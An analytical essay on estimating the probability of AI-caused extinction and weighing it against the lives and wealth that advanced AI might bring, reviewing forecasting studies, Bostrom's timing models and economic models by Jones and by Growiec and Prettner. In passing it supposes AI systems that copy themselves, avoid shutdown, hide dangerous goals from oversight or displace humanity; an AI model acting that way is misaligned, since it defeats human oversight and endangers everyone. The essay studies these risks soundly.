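Four months of argument in the tournament hardly moved either side. In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned experts. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median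 concerned participant 31.

They were estimating the chance that, by 2100, AI causes human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy under $1 trillion. This is narrower than the usual sense of existential catastrophe, because it excludes a future in which AI systems permanently rule over billions of people in a rich economy. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk.

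Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. Their expectations for the near future also did not differ much. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

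The two sides also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would beat humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome (extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low well-being) within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about timing. A critic who opposes delay might be reassured by the sceptics' low figure for 2100 and overlook the higher risk they saw over the longer term.

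The two groups disagreed because they started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group reasoned from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and expected humanity to fare badly once something more intelligent appeared.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought it counted against the concerned side that good forecasters had listened to their arguments and barely changed their minds. The reader argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong and that superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also give the concerned side some reason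 for discomfort. In the tournament, strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, which suggests that they may have looked for confirming evidence where nobody would soon prove them wrong.

But the superforecasters' record on AI isn't good enough to settle the matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against what happened. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to the gold-level result that AI achieved at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate individuals held no consistent view on long-run risk. These scores therefore can't show whose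 forecasts for 2100 to trust, at least until the questions that come due in 2030 are scored too.

### Multiply the ways of surviving

Another approach is to break the estimate into steps. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne start by assuming that powerful AI would destroy humanity, then ask what could save us. They call the answers "survival stories". In the first, technical barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough. In the second, humanity bans the research. In the third, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us, and in the fourth, we can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe happens only if all four stories fail, so its probability is the product of their chances of failing, each estimated on the condition that the earlier ones have failed.

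In an invented example, someone thinks there is an 80% chance that no technical barrier holds, a 90% chance that humanity then fails to ban the research, a 40% chance that the AI then has dangerous goals, and a 50% chance that oversight then fails too.

**0.8 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.144, or 14.4%.**

An optimist who changes the last two figures to 10% and 20% gets 1.44%. It is easy to forget that each figure assumes the earlier failures have already happened. An AI with dangerous goals would have reason to hide them. If oversight fails 90% of the time against such an AI, the first answer rises from 14.4% to about 26%.

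The method makes the gap between the two groups in the collaboration less surprising. A 19% chance of failure at each of four steps gives a final probability of about 0.12%, while 67% at each gives about 20%. People who differ by that much on each of four hard questions will therefore differ more than 150-fold on the final number. The method also shows that someone with a very low estimate needs to be fairly confident in all four safeguards or extremely confident in at least one, and they can say which.

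Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objects that the model assumes that one success ends the danger. That assumption suits a sudden takeover, but AI could also weaken society gradually, as it spreads through politics, the economy and the armed forces, until a shock brings the whole system down. She compares this with a financial crisis, where banks become fragile over years unnoticed. AI that never gets past the technical barrier could still do this, so the first survival story wouldn't guarantee survival. In the invented example, the barrier has a 20% chance of holding. If gradual collapse had a 5% chance in that case, the total risk would rise by one percentage point. Vredenburgh also thinks that existential risk should include a future in which people survive with very low well-being because AI has taken most of the resources. Including that future would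 raise the total again.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

A probability calculated by multiplying four guesses is also a guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that governments shouldn't base policy on such figures. An insurer can count past car accidents, and an astronomer can combine the record of asteroid strikes with the physics of orbits. With AI there are no past extinctions to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate the probability of one, so the estimates are personal judgments expressed as numbers. A good forecasting record doesn't help much, because someone can be excellent at predicting common events and wrong by a factor of a hundred about very rare ones without this being visible in their score.

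Considerable evidence supports this objection. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times apart depending on how the question was worded. Their estimates were far lower when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events. The method used to combine estimates also has a large effect. The ordinary average of the collaboration's 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric average, which is the midpoint in terms of ratios, is about 1.5%.

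Lohn, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that a single probability hides how little anyone knows. If a die has one side with a star, two blank sides and three you haven't seen, you might put the chance of a star at one in three, going by the sides you know. But you know of only one star on the six sides, and there could be as many as four. Lohn calls these two figures Belief (1/6) and Plausibility (4/6), and the gap between them measures ignorance. An expert who gives AI catastrophe a 25% chance might have solid evidence that it is 75% likely not to happen. Or she might have almost no evidence either way, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn recommends asking experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and, separately, how strong the evidence against one is.

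That would make the discussion more honest, and sometimes it would be enough. If a precaution is worthwhile at every probability in the range, nobody needs to pick a single probability. But a range from 0.1% to 99.7% will include the break-even risk of most disputed precautions, and the government still has to decide whether to take them.

### The number behind a refusal

The usual reply to the objection is that policy decisions already depend on guesses about the future. AI Impacts makes this argument and adds that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever decides. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger similarly says that decision-makers rely on implicit forecasts anyway.

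One can work out the implied guess. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of losing everything at stake, but would itself use up 0.1% of it. If the risk is p, the expected saving is half of p, which equals 0.1% when p is 0.2%. A minister who rejects the precaution on expected value is therefore acting as if the risk were below 0.2%, even if she declines to give a number. The median sceptic in the collaboration could consistently agree with her, having put the risk at 0.12%, but the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament could not, having put the risk of extinction alone at 0.38%.

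The calculation only sets an upper limit on the minister's estimate of the risk, and it doesn't show that she is wrong. It also assumes she accepts both other figures. The break-even risk is 2% if she thinks the precaution would remove a twentieth of the risk instead of half, or if she accepts the halving but thinks the true cost is ten times higher. Her refusal may then reflect her view of the precaution more than her view of AI. She might also reject the precaution because a cheaper one would do the same job, or because she expects to know much more in a year and can still act then.

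The argument also has a problem if she has to apply it to every speculative danger. If a thousand unrelated hazards each needed a separate precaution that used 0.1% of everything at stake, the precautions would use all of it. She would eventually have to rank the hazards, and she would still need the unreliable estimates to do that.

Finally, she may not be deciding by expected value. Some people believe a government shouldn't restrict what citizens do without evidence they can check for themselves, and others prefer rules that don't use probabilities. A minister who rejects the precaution for either reason could still privately think the risk is 10%.

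## Count the lives a delay would cost

The precaution in the minister's example used up 0.1% of everything at stake. When the precaution is a delay to advanced AI, people mainly give up the medicine it could bring, and one can estimate that loss by counting those who would die before the medicine arrived.

### A year of deaths

About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If a safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from the day its developers switched it on, 0.75% of humanity would die during a year's delay. Extinction would kill everyone, so the delay would save as many lives as it lost, in expectation, if it cut the probability of extinction by 0.75 percentage points.

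This exchange rate assumes that AI prevents every death, including those from accidents and murder. If it prevented only a tenth of them, a year's delay would lead to 6.2 million avoidable deaths, and cutting extinction risk by 0.075 percentage points would justify it. The rate also counts every death equally, although many of the people who die each year are old. That is fair if AI abolishes ageing, because a woman of 85 would then gain as many years as a woman of 25. If AI only cures particular diseases, the 85-year-old might gain ten years, while the average person would lose about 40 to extinction. If ten years were typical, each death during the delay would count for a quarter as much. If AI also prevented only a tenth of deaths, the break-even cut would fall to about 0.02 points.

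New treatments also take time to reach patients, because they have to pass clinical trials and then someone has to make and distribute them. If this lag is fixed, it doesn't reduce the number of lives lost to a delay. For example, if treatments always arrive ten years after launch, moving the launch from 2030 to 2031 moves their arrival from 2040 to 2041, too late for the people who die in 2040. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor point to therefore reduces the lives lost only to the extent that the lag shrinks when the launch is delayed. Hospitals and regulators might use the extra year to prepare, and if that made up half the lost time, the break-even cut would fall from 0.75 points to about 0.38.

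Barnett has used this kind of calculation to argue against a pause. He took another writer's estimate of a 2% risk from AI and supposed that a ten-year pause would halve it. At about 68 million deaths a year, 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during a pause that removed one percentage point of risk. By the same calculation, even a two-year pause with that benefit would not be worth it. The other writer replied that 2% was only a lower bound and that a pause would probably remove more than one percentage point of risk a year. The writer agreed that pausing would be a mistake if it removed less than that and future lives counted for nothing. The two largely agreed on how many lives would be lost in a year of delay, but disagreed about how much risk the delay would remove.

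The chance of dying in a given year varies widely around the average. In American figures from 2019, a 25-year-old man had about a 4.3% chance of dying before he turned 45, or about 0.2 percentage points a year. On a purely selfish calculation, he should accept a year's delay if it cuts the risk from AI by more than 0.2 points. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year would need a cut of more than ten points.

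### Launch now or never

Bostrom's figure of 97% comes from his simplest model, which covers the choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He takes 40 years as the average remaining life without it, which is world life expectancy (about 73) less the median age (a little over 30), rounded. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

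**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,**

which holds whenever x is below 97%. If success brought only 60 years instead of 1,400, the same sum would give 33%.

The general formula allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Launching is better if

**x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀),**

where m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. The table applies the formula to three possible successes.

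| What a successful launch does | Life expectancy | Break-even risk, same quality of life | Break-even risk, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents a tenth of deaths | 44 years | 10% | 55% |
| Adds 20 years | 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| Keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old | 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |

The 97% figure therefore depends on AI defeating ageing. A ten-year wait for the treatments would lower it only to about 96%, but an AI that prevented only a tenth of deaths would justify a risk of no more than 10%. Quality of life matters a great deal when the gain in years is small. If life after the launch were twice as good, the break-even risk would be 50% even if nobody lived any longer.

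The model also uses average life expectancy. If only one person in ten got the 1,400 years and everyone else's life expectancy stayed the same, the average would still rise to 176 years. The break-even risk would then be 77%, although nine people in ten would bear that risk without gaining any extra years.

The model's death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a constant rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, more than three times the 0.75% who die each year. The two differ because deaths cluster in old age. This doesn't affect the choice between now and never, which depends only on total years. But Bostrom's models of when to launch start from the same 2.5%, so they make a wait of a few years look more harmful than it is.

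### What the extra centuries are worth

The 97% treats 1,400 years as exactly 35 times as valuable as 40. Bostrom doubts that most people see it that way, since few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining life or kills them at once. In later models he uses a curve on which each extra year adds less than the one before. The value of a life grows in proportion to

**years^(1 − gamma),**

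where gamma measures risk aversion. At a gamma of zero every year counts the same, and studies in health economics suggest a value of about 0.26. On that curve, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, and the break-even risk for launching now or never falls only to 93%.

A gamma of 0.26 may still overstate the risk many people would accept. Someone with that gamma refuses the coin flip but would accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. If a more cautious person would accept at most 10%, and the same kind of curve describes their preferences, their break-even risk for 1,400 years is 42%. For someone who would accept only a 1% chance of death to double their remaining years, it is 5%. Health economists study choices about ordinary lifespans, so all of these figures, including the 93%, extrapolate far beyond the evidence.

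Caring less about the distant future also has a large effect on the break-even risk. If each year counts 3% less than the year before, 1,400 years count as only 33, and 40 years count as 18, so the break-even risk is 44%. This fits the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where the best choice at that discount rate, with no prospect of making AI safer, is to launch at once if the risk is 20% and never if it is 50%.

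### Priority for the worst-off

Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because the old and sick can't wait, and the poor have less to lose and more to gain. He points out that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger.

The effect depends on what being badly off means. If it means having few years left, the old count for more and the case for speed grows, but if it means having lived few years, the young count for more. Bostrom rejects the second idea with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He doesn't think the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to it just for having lived fewer years.

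Another view is that a life is complete at about seventy. Deaths after that age would then be a small loss, while a failed launch would deprive the young of years they badly need, so the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom replies that years after seventy seem less valuable today because they often bring illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't establish that a death at 85 is as bad as a death at 25, which must be true if a simple count of lives is to be the right measure.

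### Add the people who might be born

All these figures leave out future generations. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated that the stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could support a hundred billion trillion people at a time. Each second of delay in settling them would lose more than ten trillion possible lives. But if that future would last a billion years, a year's delay would lose only a billionth of what extinction would. The delay would then break even if it cut the risk of extinction by a ten-millionth of a percentage point, which is 7.5 million times smaller than the 0.75 points needed when counting only people alive today.

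If the value of future lives fell by 3% a year, a year's delay would lose about 3% of the total, and the break-even cut would jump to about three percentage points. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, usually reject such discounting in moral questions.

Someone torn between the two views can't easily average them, because the impersonal view's totals are so large that they would dominate the average even if that view seemed very unlikely to be right. Bostrom has suggested instead that moral views could share influence like parties in a parliament. In an online discussion of the 2026 paper, he said that the person-affecting view might deserve some seats, but that he wouldn't endorse it as the whole truth.

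### If AI inherits the future

Barnett argues that the usual impersonal case for delay doesn't follow from utilitarianism alone. If an asteroid wiped out all complex life, no civilisation would follow, but an AI that killed or displaced humanity might build a civilisation of its own. If its members were conscious, an impartial utilitarian would have to count their well-being too. Anyone who treats that future as worthless needs a further premise, which Barnett suspects is usually a preference for the human species as such. He allows that a utilitarian could supply a different premise, for example that AIs won't be conscious or that their rule would cause immense suffering, but he says supporters of delay rarely argue for one.

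The case for delay survives even if an AI future has some value. If that future were worth 90% as much as a human one, extinction would still lose a tenth of an astronomical total. The cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay would rise only from a ten-millionth of a percentage point to a millionth. For it to reach 0.75 points, the two futures would have to match in value to within about one part in 7.5 million. Barnett has a better argument, from ignorance. He says that an AI civilisation could turn out far better or far worse than a human one, and that we have no reason to assume either. If he is right, we can't tell whether the impersonal argument favours delay.

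One critic replied that Barnett had made a very strong claim about the value of AI civilisation without evidence, and that calling the opposite view speciesist just shifts the burden of proof. Hardly anyone doubts that humans have experiences and preferences that matter morally, but it is an open question whether AI systems will. Another critic argued that people share far more values with the next human generation than they would with AI systems, so a world under AI control would probably contain less of what people care about. Barnett answered that human data and training methods will shape these AIs, so they won't be arbitrary minds.

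One can also accept Barnett's point about strict utilitarianism and still value humanity's survival, as some of his critics did. Barnett doubts that most people care much about it. He imagines offering them a choice between a century in utopia, after which everyone dies painlessly and conscious aliens inherit the world, and two hellish years, after which a new set of humans replaces them. He expects most people to choose the century. They probably would, but people now alive fare so much better in that option that choosing it is weak evidence of how much they value humanity's survival. A fairer test would give them equally good lives in both cases and vary only whether humanity continues.

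### Who agreed to the operation

A patient who chooses risky surgery risks only her own life, but launching a superintelligence would risk everyone's, including the lives of people who would refuse. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

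Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want. If you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects they would find the question absurd and wouldn't name 20% or even 1%. He calls it a kind of paternalism to insist that people would choose the gamble if they understood their own interests. He has no survey to support his guess. But what people would say matters a great deal, because the break-even risk fell from 93% to 5% for a person who would accept only a 1% chance of death to double their remaining years.

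In the online discussion, Bostrom separated the analysis from the decision. A patient decides whether to have surgery, but someone else can still work out what she stands to gain and lose. The same is true of AI, whoever ought to decide. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but not of acting on the result without asking.

Bostrom also agreed that people want things the model leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. In the paper he argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while young people want an earlier one for their parents' sake. A wish for humanity to continue doesn't cancel out this way.

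A footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* allows the risk in the model to stand for the share of humanity expected to die. One reader objected that the model would then also favour killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the model only identifies when average life expectancy rises, and that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. He added that killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting a technology proceed, even if the average outcome is the same.

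Readers made a similar distinction about deaths during a delay. One compared a government that blocks AI research to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head while the patient dies. Another replied that the disease kills the patient, and that failing to prevent a death isn't as bad as causing one. If that is right, a death AI causes should count for more than one it could have prevented, and a year's delay would be worth accepting for a cut in risk of less than 0.75 points.

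### Medicine without superintelligence

Bostrom's main models compare superintelligence with a world in which people keep dying at today's rate. Several readers objected that ordinary research, or AI well short of superintelligence, might also extend lives. They complained that he had modelled the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimated how likely such medical progress was.

Bostrom writes that if people became confident that a breakthrough would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because most of them would still be alive. He gives no probability for such a breakthrough, but says that longevity research has been slow so far and that weaker AI might speed it up.

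The choice between superintelligence now and never depends heavily on the chance of reaching very long lives without it. Suppose people alive today had a 20% chance of reaching a life expectancy of 1,400 years without superintelligence. Their average life expectancy would be 312 years, and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 78%. At a 50% chance, the break-even risk would be 49%. More modest progress would barely matter, since doubling life expectancy from 40 years to 80 lowers the break-even risk only to 94%.

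### A narrow model as policy advice

The prospect of the paper reaching policymakers gives Häggström nightmares. He suspects Bostrom could reply that he had merely worked out what one moral view implies. But Häggström thinks a researcher is responsible for choosing to publish that analysis now and leave the impersonal one for later. Other readers complained that Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding in the same sentence that he is considering only the interests of people now alive.

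*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does contain the caveats. Bostrom says in the abstract that his analysis takes a person-affecting view, and near the end he writes that it doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But he then sums up the practical lesson as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards advanced AI and be ready to pause briefly before fully deploying it. That slogan is easy to repeat without the caveats. When one reader predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible and said that much of his other work had the same problem.

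## Weigh economic growth against extinction risk

Bostrom's life-expectancy model counts years of life, but advanced AI could also make people much richer, and a critic of delay might think the added wealth alone justifies some danger. Economists have a standard way to test that view, because governments already compare money with lives when they decide whether a safer road is worth building.

### How long to run a dangerous machine

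In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) begins with the value of a year of life. A typical US estimate values a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, about six times the $40,000 an average American consumes annually. At that ratio, a typical person would give up about 6% of a year's consumption to avoid a 1% chance of losing that year.

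Jones then imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year it runs, but also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. (He made up the 1% for illustration.) People would pay 6% of their consumption to avoid a 1% risk of death, and the AI offers them 10% to accept it, so they should run it. But as they get richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more by comparison. They should switch the AI off when

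**value of a year of life (in years of consumption) = growth rate ÷ annual risk.**

Here 10% ÷ 1% is 10, so they should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption instead of six.

How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, or gamma. (This gamma applies to income, so it isn't comparable to the 0.26 that Bostrom took from health economics, which applies to years of life.) With a gamma of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The value of a year of life then rises from six to ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance that the AI kills everyone. With a gamma of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a risk of about 4%. With a gamma of 3, they should stop after 2.4 years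 and a risk of about 2%.

The answer is also very sensitive to the annual risk. With logarithmic utility, doubling that risk from 1% to 2% changes the best choice from 40 years of AI to none. At 2%, people should stop using AI once a year of life is worth five years' consumption, and it is already worth six.

Poorer people have more to gain from growth. On Jones's curve for a gamma of 2, people in a country half as rich as the United States value a year of life at two and a half years' consumption. At an annual risk of 1%, they should run the AI for about 11 years and accept a total risk of 11%, while Americans would stop at 4%. But an AI that kills everyone would kill people in both countries, so one country's choice would determine the risk for both. Jones adds in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, that the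 entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person.

### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

Jones's second model has a single gamble. When people switch the AI on, it either kills everyone at once or never does. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of the usual 2%, or even becomes infinite immediately. The table gives the break-even risk, at which launching the AI is exactly as good as never having it. The last two columns assume that AI also halves the death rate.

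| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

A person with a gamma of 2 would turn down infinite wealth at an 8% risk because their utility is bounded, meaning that no amount of consumption can raise it above a ceiling. On Jones's curve, that person's utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average and death counts as zero. Life today scores 6. Doubling consumption raises the score to 6.5, doubling it again gives 6.75, and infinite consumption gives 7. Moving from 6 to 7 justifies a risk of at most one in seven, or about 14%. Given how Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of that gain anyway, which halves the maximum acceptable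 risk to the 7.1% in the table.

Logarithmic utility, where gamma is exactly 1, has no upper bound, so infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses a gamma above 1.

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also read the evidence as favouring a value above 1, and treat 1.5 as realistic. But they warn that applying such estimates to extinction is untested. Economists infer gamma from people's ordinary choices about money, which are weak evidence about incomes a thousand times higher. The ceiling also assumes that no future good, however strange, would be worth much more than what money buys today. Someone who expects AI to create new kinds of happiness could reject that assumption, but would then need some other reason to put a number on the gain.

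### Add longer lives

Longer life is one such good, and Jones treats it separately. If AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy in the model rises from 100 to 200 years. At a gamma of 2, the break-even risk with 10% growth then rises from 4.9% to 29%.

Nearly all of that comes from the extra years. With Jones's discounting, a person's future is worth about 50 years of life today and 67 with the lower death rate. Risking 50 years to get 67 breaks even at a risk of 25%, even if nobody gets richer. In this model, each extra year of life counts in full apart from the discount for time, while extra income is worth less the more people have. A critic who wants to justify a risk of 20% or 30% therefore needs to argue mainly from medicine, because at a gamma of 2 or more, economic growth alone justifies a risk of only a few percent.

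Caring more about the future can raise or lower the break-even extinction risk. Jones lowers the discount rate for the case of infinite consumption and a gamma of 2. If AI doesn't affect the death rate, the break-even risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If AI halves the death rate, the break-even risk rises from 30% to 91%, partly because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. The break-even risk is 50% in a simpler example without that effect, where the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long.

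This need not contradict Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* for putting safety before speed, because Bostrom was weighing a delay, while Jones compares using AI with never using it. If AI is never used, every later generation goes without the longer lives it could bring. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety research can still lower the risk, but leaves that option out of the model.

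Jones's model, like Bostrom's, treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a random tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and for them all of these break-even risks are too high.

### A limit of 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question and get much lower answers. In their model, an AI that can do every job better than people takes over the world's important decisions. If it shares human goals, the economy grows by up to 40% a year. If its goals are wrong from the start, everyone dies at once. Without a takeover, AI poses no danger, but slow human decisions hold growth to 1.75%. Their theta measures risk aversion, as Jones's gamma does.

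For growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3% a year, the highest tolerable risk is about 45% at a theta of 1, 0.28% at 1.5 and 0.001% at 2. (Their text once gives the middle figure as 0.0028%. The table has 0.0028 as a fraction, which is 0.28%, and their later discussion gets it right.)

The middle result would be a strong argument for never building such an AI. If the risk of a takeover were the superforecasters' 0.38%, even they would have to reject building one.

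Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that starts well and kills everyone later. At a theta of 1.5, they find that the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. This repeats the earlier result, because at a discount rate of 3%, everything after 196 years counts for only 0.28% of the total. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept certain extinction after 42 years, which is a good reason to be wary of combining logarithmic utility with a 3% discount rate.

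### What one year of life costs in the model

At a theta of 1.5, the tolerable risk depends heavily on how far people already are above subsistence, the lowest level of consumption that keeps them alive. Growiec and Prettner set the value of life at that level to zero, the same as death. The paper doesn't show how the answer changes with the starting point, so the following figures are a fresh calculation from its formulas and not its own results. To a close approximation,

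**tolerable risk = 0.61 ÷ √(starting consumption as a multiple of subsistence).**

The tolerable risk is 0.28% only if people start at about 47,000 times subsistence. That number looks like an annual income in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. If people start at 100 times subsistence, under the same assumptions about AI, the tolerable risk is about 6%, more than 20 times higher.

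The starting point matters because it determines what a year of life is worth. At a theta of 1.5 and 47,000 times subsistence, a year of life is worth 432 years of consumption. Jones uses six, based on what Americans pay for safety. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, Growiec and Prettner's figure is $17 million per year of life, compared with about $250,000 in Jones's model. At a theta of 2, a year of life would be worth nearly $2 billion, and people who valued their lives that highly would avoid even everyday risks such as crossing a road.

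The last column of the table changes only the model's starting point, so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones's model.

| Theta | Value of a year of life in the paper, in years of consumption | Tolerable risk in the paper | Tolerable risk if a year of life is worth six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 432 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

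Risk aversion still matters, but far less than before. Raising theta from 1 to 2 now cuts the tolerable risk by a factor of about seven, compared with roughly 40,000 in the paper. At a theta of 1.5, the tolerable risk is now 16%, which changes the answer for most people. Somebody who shares the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% or 10% could accept the takeover if the only alternative were never having it, but the concerned group's 20% in the 2023 collaboration is still too high.

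Six isn't a perfect choice either. At a gamma of 2, Jones's curve reaches zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, so the formula implies that anyone poorer would be better off dead. Huge numbers of people live on less and want to go on living. Although the curve is a reasonable guide to what an American would risk for more wealth, it is terrible for valuing a poor person's life.

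The 1.75% growth rate without a takeover may also be too low, because Growiec and Prettner expect powerful AI to speed up growth somewhat even if humans keep making the decisions. If that raised growth to 5% a year, the tolerable risk at a theta of 2 would fall from 8% to about 4%, because people would have less to gain from handing over control. An argument that growth justifies the danger should therefore count only the growth beyond what safer AI could bring.

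### Spend instead of stopping

All these calculations are about whether to build the AI at all. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that somebody will build it and asks how much money we should spend on making it less dangerous.

Jones starts with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. People responded by cutting back on work, travel and shopping, and the American economy lost nearly 4% of its output. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so Jones suggests that a similar effort could be worthwhile. He admits that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount for Covid. A more serious problem with the comparison is that staying at home was a fairly sure way to avoid infection, while there is no comparably sure way to make AI safer by spending money.

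Valuing lives in dollars also suggests that reducing the risk is worth large sums. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person of about $85,000. The $100,000 covers only people alive today and assumes the whole risk is removed.

In Jones's main example, the risk is 1% over ten years. Spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. He calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He then runs ten million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. On average, the best spending is 8.1% of GDP a year. Spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in 65% of the simulations, while spending nothing is best in 33%, mostly where the risk is small and money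 does little to reduce it. If he also counts future people equal in number to those alive today, spending at least 1% is justified in 84% of the simulations.

In the March 2025 version of the paper, these results are inconsistent with the value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. It would cut each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The discrepancy appears to arise because the model measures spending in ten-year blocks but the value of life in single years, so it counts the benefit ten times.

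With the units matched and everything else as in the main example, no spending is worthwhile until the risk exceeds about 2.4%, compared with about 0.24% in Jones's version. At a risk of 5%, the corrected formula gives spending of about 8% of GDP a year. The simulations appear to have the same mismatch, and by a rough estimate only about 15% of them would justify any spending once it is corrected. The assumptions Jones chose therefore don't support the finding that spending 1% of GDP is worthwhile in most scenarios.

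The case for spending much more on safety is still good. One percent of GDP is $850 per American. Counting only American lives, at $10 million each, a year of that spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.0085 percentage points. If the risk is 1%, that means removing slightly less than a hundredth of it. Jones assumes, without measurements, that the spending would remove about one three-hundredth. Someone who thinks that hundreds of billions of dollars a year would achieve three times as much has a reasonable case for spending 1% of GDP.

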